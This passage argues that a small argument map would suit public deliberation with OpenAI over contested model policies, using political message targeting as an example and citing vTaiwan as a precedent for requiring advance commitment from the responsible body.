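A small argument map would suit this kind of exchange because it would cover only the few questions on which the company and the public disagree. Under "Should the model write political messages for particular groups of voters?", OpenAI could enter its concern about large-scale targeting. One participant might answer that candidates with little money also need help reaching voters, and another might suggest limiting the number of messages. A language model could place these points on the map, and the participants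 who made them could check the placement. The company would still need to promise in advance to answer what people wrote. Even vTaiwan, which had no legal force, started a discussion only after the responsible agency had agreed to take part.
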